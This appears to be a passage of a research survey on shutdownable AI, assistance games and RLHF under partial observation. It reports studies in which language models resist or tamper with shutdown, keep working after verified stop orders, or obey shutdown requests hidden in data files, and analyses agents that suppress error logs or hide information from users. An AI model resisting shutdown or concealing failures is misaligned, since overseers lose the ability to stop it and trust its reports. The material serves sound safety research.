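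An honest agent would get an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Q-learning kept getting caught, which lowered its reward but let the supervisor see that the reward function has a flaw. The disadvantage of an agent that ignores modifications to its actions is that it also ignores damage to itself, as the whisky column shows. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases, but only by deciding in advance which changes the agent should treat as part of the world.

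The finding that learning agents can be indifferent to interruption extends to neural networks, at least in a small grid, but only with a suitable learning objective and an accurate record of which action the agent took. Developers who train language models with rewards mostly use policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C, so the theorem gives little reason to expect indifference from those models.

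### Neutrality about when shutdown comes

A more recent proposal tries to train indifference directly. It responds to a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about tampering with its off switch only because of the results. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it is switched off, it will reliably prevent the switch from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause its own shutdown. It will leave the switch alone only if it has no preference between the two.

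Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. A POST agent prefers a short run with 3 coins to a short run with 2, but has no preference between either of these and a long run with 4. This differs from valuing them equally, because an agent that valued the 2-coin short run exactly as much as the long one would prefer the 3-coin short run to the long one. An agent has a preference if it always chooses one option, and lacks one if it chooses at random. A POST agent therefore first picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

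POST is meant to produce a further property called Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it is shut down early and 20 if it is shut down late, and early shutdown has a probability of 80 percent. By giving up 1 point in either case, the agent can reduce that probability to 20 percent. This would raise its expected score from 12 to 17, so an agent that maximises expected score would do it. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Giving up the point would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 19 instead of 20 in a long one, so it leaves the shutdown time alone. Thornley proved that POST implies Neutrality when the agent also meets some other conditions.

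Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward designed to produce POST, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row and cannot tell the rounds apart. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long run with more coins. The power of λ penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short run in the first round has its second reward multiplied by 0.95 if it chooses short again and by 1.05 if it chooses long. The agent can't tell which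 round it is in, so it can't alternate deliberately, and its best strategy is to choose each length half the time.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in gridworlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two possible lengths, the entropy is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the fraction of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run. The agents learned to score well on both.

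In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks and tested them in environments they had not seen in training. The newer version of the paper reports neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77 for two kinds of deep reinforcement-learning agent trained with DReST. An agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time would score 0.75, so these agents are some way from an even split. Both scored 0.74 for usefulness, which was 11 and 18 percent higher than the scores of agents trained with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better in the environments they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising those environments.

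They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Of the test prompts, 500 had the same form but used new kinds of task. Another 500 tested Neutrality itself by offering the model a chance to give something up to delay shutdown, as in the example above.

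| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The first row is close to ideal because both models almost never chose a bad run after training. The second row matters more for safety. A neutral agent never pays, but these models would still pay about a quarter of the time if they sampled their answers from the measured probabilities. The third row looks better because it counts only the most probable answer.

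Control prompts suggest the two models learned different things. When delaying shutdown gave a better score for both lengths, a neutral agent should choose the delay, and Qwen tended to. Llama became less likely to affect the shutdown time at all. That may be safer, but it isn't the property the training was meant to produce. The experiment tested only single choices from a list, so it does not show how either model would behave during a long task. POST also does not stop an agent from creating other agents that lack it, if doing so would help at every length.

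### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 4. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses it only half the time and averages 51. The number of coins it can lose this way has no limit, though with two run lengths the loss stays below half of what an ordinary agent would collect. With ten equally likely lengths, the loss could approach 90 percent.

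Thorstad compares this agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes, reasoning that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That reasoning treats going to jail as fixed, when it depends on whether he pays. The usefulness scores above do not resolve the objection, because they measure performance within the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it.

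Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify such a loss. Thornley's theorem about off switches assumes that the agent cares about tampering only because of its results. But an agent with some concern for human wishes would also care about disobedience itself. A request to shut down also gives the agent information, since people rarely make urgent requests without a reason. The theorem doesn't address whether trained agents have enough concern for human wishes, which is an empirical question.

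Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which also predicts that agents will avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations seen during training. In a new situation, each reward function that favours shutdown then has many equally likely counterparts that favour staying on, because an agent can keep running in many ways but be off in only one. With ten alternative states that a patient agent could keep returning to, shutdown would be best under roughly one reward function in eleven. But trained networks generalise. A model that has learned not to steal in familiar cases is unlikely to steal in a slightly unfamiliar one, so the counterparts are not all equally likely. Without that assumption, the theorem cannot be used to estimate how often a trained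 model would resist shutdown.

### Shutdown tests on language models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task and learned partway through that it would be shut down before finishing. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

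The wording of instructions strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad's account of the results, the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent, and telling it that the instruction took priority over all others lowered the rate to 2 percent.

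Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions, rather than a drive for self-preservation, caused the models to resist shutdown. The models were told to finish a task but not clearly told which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions spelled out what complying involved. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive.

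Ambiguous instructions probably explain much of the models' resistance to shutdown, but it isn't clear that they explain all of it. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Resistance that depends on ambiguity can still do harm, because an operator in an emergency may well give an ambiguous order.

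Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on more varied tasks. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observed how the model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Six versions of the request gave different reasons for stopping, and the model could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

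Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check the source. In a third set, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore such a request, because text in a data file does not come from its operator.

| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench with signature check | Without it | Hidden requests that stopped the model |
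|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low non-compliance rate is therefore not always a good sign. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 treated both kinds as suspect, but it complied with every genuine request on this benchmark once it could verify them. The two sets of genuine requests also differed in other ways, such as how often the test reminded the model that it could check, so the signature may not account for the whole improvement.

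On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models replied that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though such replies may not reveal the real cause. The wording of the request again affected compliance. Qwen failed to comply with 18 percent of plain orders to stop on SWE-chat, while the seven models together failed only 0.3 percent of the time when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This fits the DeepMind explanation, since a cancelled task leaves no conflict between finishing and stopping.

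These rates may understate the problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts about 95 percent likely, on average, to be evaluations, compared with 79 percent for SWE-chat. The method also measures only whether a model obeys a request it receives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

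### Missing premises

None of these failures refutes a theorem about shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong proved that an agent will not learn to avoid interruptions if it learns by a suitable algorithm, explores everything, and is interrupted by having actions imposed on it. Language models learn first by imitating text and then mostly by policy-gradient methods. In ShutdownMod the request is text that the model must interpret and choose to obey, whereas in the theorem an interruption takes effect whatever the agent would have chosen. The theorem also describes the limit of endless learning, so no finite test could contradict it.

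The same applies to the off-switch game, where an AI defers if it is unsure what the human wants and treats her decision as evidence from someone rational. When a model confirms that a shutdown order is genuine and keeps working, at least one of those premises is missing, but the test does not show which. The model may think the original task is all the user wants, believe the operator is making a mistake, or not be choosing actions by their value to the human. Low rates of continuing after a shutdown order are equally weak evidence for the theorem, since a model may stop because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

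To test whether a theorem is useful in practice, researchers have to build a system that meets its premises and check whether it behaves as predicted. Overman and Bayati met one premise in their ToolEmu experiment by giving both players the same reward. Cullen and colleagues came closer to a full test in their work on shutdown. They trained models to satisfy POST, confirmed that they did so on new tasks, and then tested for Neutrality, which POST implies under Thornley's other conditions. The models moved in the predicted direction but still put a probability of 23 to 30 percent on paying to delay shutdown. Either POST weakened on the unfamiliar prompts or the models did not meet one of the other conditions. Thornley's proof assumes that an agent satisfies POST exactly in every situation, but a trained network satisfies it approximately, and perhaps only on prompts like those it has seen.

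## Assistance games with partial observation and at larger scale

People mostly want an assistant to work out what they need and help them get it, which has nothing to do with shutdown. In an assistance game, where only the human knows the shared reward, optimal play can produce this behaviour. Both players gain when the human teaches and the AI learns, although the reward itself includes neither teaching nor learning. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that such an AI would also ask questions when the answers matter to its decisions.

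### Teaching and asking in a small game

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human knows θ, but the robot starts by treating every value as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

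A human working alone would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips makes 90 more, worth 46.8, while a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own move but gains 3.2 on the robot's. The total values of her three options are 92θ, 51 and 92(1 − θ), so she makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

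The same payoffs determine how much a question is worth. Suppose the robot gets no demonstration but can ask for θ. If it doesn't ask, it makes 50 of each, for a payoff of 50. If it knew θ, its payoff would average 67.8, so it should ask as long as asking reduces its payoff by less than 17.8. A robot that already knew θ was above 0.6 would make 90 paperclips whatever the answer, so it should not ask.

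A human can teach a robot her goal through her actions only if the robot expects her to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure with two possible target shapes. After two blocks, the human's next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. If the robot assumes she acts as though she were alone, it expects her to choose the side every time under A and half the time under B. If its initial probability for A is b, seeing a block placed at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the result is still below one half, so the robot finishes shape B. A human who wants A then has no move that would prevent this, even though the robot is uncertain, shares her goal and updates its beliefs correctly under its assumption.

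If the robot expects the person to teach it what she wants, it assumes that she would have put the block on top, where its meaning is clear, if she wanted B. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants A, whatever it believed beforehand.

The robot that expects teaching can also go wrong if people don't teach. Suppose b is 0.3. The robot that takes people's moves literally builds the wrong shape for everyone who wants A, which is 30 percent of cases. If people who want B choose between side and top at random, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape for half of them, or 35 percent of cases. Unlike the people who want A from the literal robot, these people can get the right shape by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue for the robot that expects teaching because it leaves the human in control of the outcome even when its model of her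 is inaccurate.

### When the assistant should hide something

In standard assistance games, both players see the full state of the world, but only the user knows the goal. Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the world and asked whether an assistant that shares the user's goal would ever reduce what the user sees.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who didn't know the state could produce the second from the first, by deleting or scrambling parts, but not the reverse. For example, a log file is more informative than the same file with the error messages removed.

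If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies never uses such actions. Suppose an assistant is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation fails half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected value is −0.5, so she doesn't run it. The optimal assistant turns logging on first, so she runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and the average payoff is 0.5. By contrast, an assistant trained on human approval may have a reason to hide the failure.

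Private information gives the assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. If two of the five available versions work, a user with the full list picks a working one 40 percent of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she always picks one that works. Every optimal pair of policies in this example involves interference, and the user doesn't need to realise that anything is missing.

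The theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker assumes that she can ignore whatever she doesn't need. Here the user can't ignore the right entries, because she doesn't know which ones are incompatible. The assistant conveys this by leaving those entries out of the list, and restoring them would remove that information.

Emmons and colleagues also judge the assistant's policy as a whole. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions work, which she could not learn from the full list. The policy therefore doesn't count as interference, although its individual actions do. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense. If one policy gave the user less information than another with the same effects, the assistant could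 switch to the more informative one and she could ignore the extra information herself, just as a single decision-maker would.

A second incentive comes from the assistant's need to learn what the user wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors, one made by AMD and one by Intel, and getting the brand she prefers is worth 1. Later the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and an ordinary one for her, and getting the type she prefers is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the real options, she picks her favourite brand and reveals nothing about GPUs, so it has to guess the type later. With even odds on each preference, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it falsely labels one of the computers as a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the expected total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

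Here the assistant shows the user a machine that doesn't exist. If she knows that it sometimes does this, she can allow for it and keep her beliefs accurate on average, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. A user who doesn't know will believe something false. The assistant could ask the user directly, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind settings with so many decisions that constant questions would burden her.

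Human error creates another incentive to withhold information, even if neither player has private information. Consider a noisily rational user (β = 1) who must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4, so she chooses it 98 percent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better option is worth 7, but she errs 27 percent of the time when it is worth 1, and her average falls to 3.86.

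This result depends heavily on the model of error. The summary does better only because a noisily rational person becomes careless when she learns that little is at stake. The calculation does not include the manual's length, although people probably do make more mistakes with long documents. Emmons and colleagues also prove that full information is at least as good for a sufficiently erratic user.

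The remedies differ for the three incentives:

| Reason to interfere | Assistant can send messages | User can send messages | User plays optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on private knowledge (CUDA list) | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Learn the user's preferences (two computers) | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Reduce the user's errors (manual or summary) | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

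The results about messages assume that messages take no time or effort, are unlimited and are perfectly understood, so a shortened list could still be best for a user in a hurry. The optimal user in the two-computers example would also have to behave oddly, choosing AMD or Intel as a code for her opinion of GPUs. This works only if she and the assistant agreed on the code beforehand.

When the user also knows something useful, hiding options from her wastes some of that knowledge. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees one number for each product, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide products before she chooses. If she always picks the product with the highest number she can see, and the assistant sees all five of its numbers, her choice is worth 1.33 on average when nothing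 is hidden. Hiding the two or three products with the assistant's lowest numbers raises this to 1.42, but hiding four lowers it back to 1.33. An assistant that sees none of its numbers only lowers the average by hiding products. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best in the simulations by hiding four products, which made the choice for her.

The lesson that a helpful assistant never blocks its user's view therefore doesn't hold for single actions. This makes oversight harder, because evidence that an assistant left something out doesn't show whether it was serving the user. An assistant that searches the web and returns a summary constantly leaves things out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that such systems could disclose what they have hidden and let users override the decision to hide it.

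### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The small games also leave open whether anyone could compute a good policy for a realistic task. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues made a game based on Minecraft in which a human and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the human sees the plan for the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

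PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. With the best of many PPO variants, the assistant built 7 percent of the house. That variant needed extra training signals and a reward that counted only the assistant's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could encourage an assistant to stop the human from building.

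Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. AlphaZero can simulate a move because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant can't do this directly, since the human's next move and the reward both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to make four predictions from the history of the game:

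- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward will follow
- which block belongs in each cell of the finished house
- what the human will do next

To evaluate an action, the search samples a likely human move, averages the reward over the predicted house plans, and continues from the resulting position. The network then learns from the search and from what happened in the game. AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house when paired with a simulated human, who made 158 block changes, down from 200 when working alone. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

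The simulated human matters as much as the algorithm. The reward-maximising humans that built far faster than real people also produced the worst assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and trained a network to imitate them, but its small errors accumulated, and it had finished only 41 percent of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. Combining imitation with search brought this to 75 percent. They used this combined model to train the final assistant and compare it with two others:

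| Assistant | House completed | Changes by simulated human | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation, so the gap between them may partly reflect the amount of practice. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF, the usual way to train chatbots on human ratings, because a rater can hardly judge single moves such as a step to the left.

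Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the three assistants at 1.7, 3.1 and 4.0 out of 5. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer block changes than when working alone. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest, although nobody had programmed it to respond to corrections this way. The study is small and covers one kind of task, but it confirms that an assistant can be useful even when it is very uncertain about the goal, and that the result carries over from simulated humans to real ones.

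### Language models that ask before acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to language models. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question and answer.

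Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right action has a payoff of 1, and each exchange with the user reduces the payoff by c. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.5 and asking first has a payoff of 1 − c. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, acting at once has an expected payoff of 1 − c/2, because a correction is needed only half the time. The assistant should then act first if a wrong attempt does no damage.

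REVOIR followed this pattern on a set of ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it used fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method in that comparison used more. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model that Patel and colleagues trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. However, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users.

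Ordinary language models don't reliably behave this way unaided. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user. In a typical case, the user wanted a particular toy excavator but said only "I need something to keep him busy". When a model decided it knew enough, it ranked 15 possible tasks. The models put the right task first 22 percent of the time for shopping, 28 percent for professional work and 32 percent for coding. Guessing would score 7 percent, and people reached 48 percent. One model scored 54 percent on shopping and another scored 61 percent on coding, although Dai and colleagues describe people as better than every model.

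They ran the models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, and newer models have since replaced most of them. More reasoning might not have helped, though. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher effort settings, apparently because they used the effort to improve their answers. In the study by Dai and colleagues, further training helped a small model, but it still did worse than people.

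When an agent is trained on simulated users, an inaccurate model of the human is again a problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that one agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user revealed another piece of the hidden goal each time. The agent learned to ask specific questions only after training with a stricter simulated user.

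### Facts that only the assistant knows

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games also remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on the human's opinion. The Minecraft experiment doesn't test this claim. Both players see the whole grid, so the assistant knows nothing about the house that the human doesn't. It also can't send messages or take an action that changes only what the human sees. Observation interference is therefore impossible in this game, whatever the assistant has learned.

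The hidden fact is again what the user wants in the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, as it is in recent theory. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove their results on learning for games in which the human knows the hidden state and the assistant sees only her actions.

The argument about deception also requires a way to measure the true reward. In Minecraft, a program compares the house with the plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose having another model judge the result from a description of the task, or checking code with hidden tests. An assistant then gains nothing by concealing a bug that the tests would catch. If neither the tests nor the judge would detect the bug, the assistant gets no more reward for reporting it than for keeping quiet, just like an assistant that depends on a human's approval.

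Researchers could test this directly by giving the Minecraft assistant a view of weak ground that the human can't see and control over part of her display. They could then check whether it reveals the weak ground and whether it alters the display for other reasons. They would also have to ask players what they believed during the game, because Emmons and colleagues' proof that users keep accurate beliefs covers only users who know the assistant's policy.

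## Learning from human comparisons when the human sees only part

An assistant trained on human approval can learn only from what people can judge. Developers train most chatbots this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the AI then trains to score well on the reward model. In theory, this works very well if people see everything the AI did.

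### What comparisons can determine

The return G of a trajectory (one run of a task) is the discounted sum of its rewards. Suppose a human sees two complete trajectories, s and s′. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that she prefers s:

P(s preferred to s′) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

This is the noisily rational human again, except that here a larger β means fewer errors. For a given β, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns. With β = 1, a human who prefers s to s′ 73 percent of the time must value s 1 higher, and one who prefers it 88 percent of the time must value it 2 higher. A learner that knows β and has enough comparisons can work out the difference in returns between any two trajectories. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result, which comes from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues.

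Comparisons cannot reveal whether the same constant has been added to every return, because that changes none of the differences between returns. They also may not reveal how a return divides into rewards for single steps. For example, if every trajectory passes through the same two steps, comparisons cannot show which of the two earned the reward. Neither unknown matters for training, because the best policy depends only on the differences between trajectories' returns.

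Given enough feedback from a noisy but well-meaning human, a learner can find the policy she would want, but the proof assumes she sees whole trajectories. People who use a coding agent typically see only a summary and perhaps a log.

### The observed objective

Lang and colleagues keep the noise formula but show the human only an observation of each trajectory, such as its log. Several trajectories can produce the same log, so she forms a belief about which trajectory produced each log and compares the returns she expects under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns G_obs, the return she expects after seeing the log. It then trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs, which is the observed objective, J_obs. The true objective, J, is the average of G.

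In a hypothetical example, two agents do a task in which success is worth 1 and failure 0. The first succeeds 60 percent of the time and shows its errors. The second succeeds 40 percent of the time but always leaves a clean log, and a user who sees a clean log is 90 percent sure that the task succeeded.

| | Open agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| True objective J | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Observed objective J_obs | 0.6 | 0.9 |
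| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Average underestimate | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

Training selects the hiding agent even though it does the job worse. More comparisons would not help, since the user's answers already reflect her beliefs perfectly. This problem differs from over-optimising a proxy reward that fits people's judgements badly.

Two definitions use the last two rows of the table. The overestimate for a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimate is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimate and its J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and its J are both lower, so it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. The hiding agent shows deceptive inflation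 relative to the open one. It does not show overjustification, because users sometimes underestimate it and never underestimate the open agent.

Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to fail if each trajectory always produces the same observation. A policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show at least one of them when compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

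The proof uses the fact that, for any trajectory, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's trajectories, this difference equals J_obs − J. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its average difference is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate or a lower average underestimate. In the example, the average difference is 0.5 for the hiding agent and 0 for the open one.

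The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen. A policy counts as "deceptive" if it scores better by leaving people with beliefs that are too favourable, whether or not the agent intends this. A policy can also be better than it looks and still count as a failure, because the definitions compare it with the best policy available.

Training favors the hiding agent only because the user is wrong about how often it succeeds. If she knew its success rate, she would give a clean log from it a 40 percent chance of success, and training would favor the open agent. Lang and colleagues prove in general that J_obs equals J for a human who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so even a user who had learned how often a clean log means success might soon be wrong again.

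### Suspicion, optimism and silence

Emmons and colleagues' optimal assistant turned logging on before it installed CUDA. Lang and colleagues study RLHF on similar installation tasks. An agent first installs a basic package, worth 1, and may then try to install a second one. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds, −5 if it fails visibly and −6 if it fails and the agent suppresses the error message. NumPy, a Python library, is worth 5 if it installs and −1 if it doesn't. Normal logging shows a message when CUDA installs successfully but not when NumPy does. In the table, the numbers in brackets are true returns.

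| Second package | User's belief if the log doesn't mention it | Best policy | What RLHF learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds 50% of the time | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Install, log normally (3.5) | Install, suppress errors (3.0) |
| CUDA, succeeds 10% of the time | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Don't try (1) | Install, log normally (−2.5) |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | 90% that it installed | Install, log normally (3) | Don't try (1) |

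The first row is a straightforward case of deceptive inflation. In the second, the user is so suspicious that when the agent sensibly stops, it looks to her as if it has hidden a failure, and she values its log at −4.4. She rates the agent higher if it tries an installation that will probably fail and shows the error. This is overjustification, and it shows that a more sceptical evaluator isn't always a remedy.

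The third row shows both failures, and I find it hard to see a reviewer catching it from the log.

A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so an agent that does nothing produces the same log as one that succeeded, without risking a visible error.

Lang and colleagues confirmed these outcomes by training on the choices of simulated humans. They also showed that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a separate reward model.

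### Modelling what the human believes

The human cannot always fix this by answering more cleverly. Suppose an agent can choose a, b or c, where c is best, b and c look identical to her, and an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. Whatever answers she gives, the learned reward must be the same for b and c, so she cannot get training to select c. If that reward is higher than the reward for a, training selects b, because an attempt at b never ends in a. If it is lower, training selects a.

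A developer may be able to do better by taking the user's beliefs into account. In the example with two agents, suppose the developer knows that a clean log makes the user 90 percent sure of success. The user's ratings of the open agent's logs show that she values success at 1 and failure at 0. Her rating of 0.9 for a clean log then follows from her belief and isn't a sign that she likes clean logs. If the training system can detect which runs succeeded, it scores the hiding agent at 0.4 and ranks the open one higher.

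This repair assumes that success is worth the same to her with or without a message. Without that assumption, the developer has two unknowns, the value *x* of a silent success and the value *y* of a silent failure, and only one equation:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

The sensible solution is x = 1 and y = 0. But x = 0.5 and y = 4.5 fits her answers equally well, and with those values the hiding agent is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.9. Further comparisons of the same logs could not rule out the second solution.

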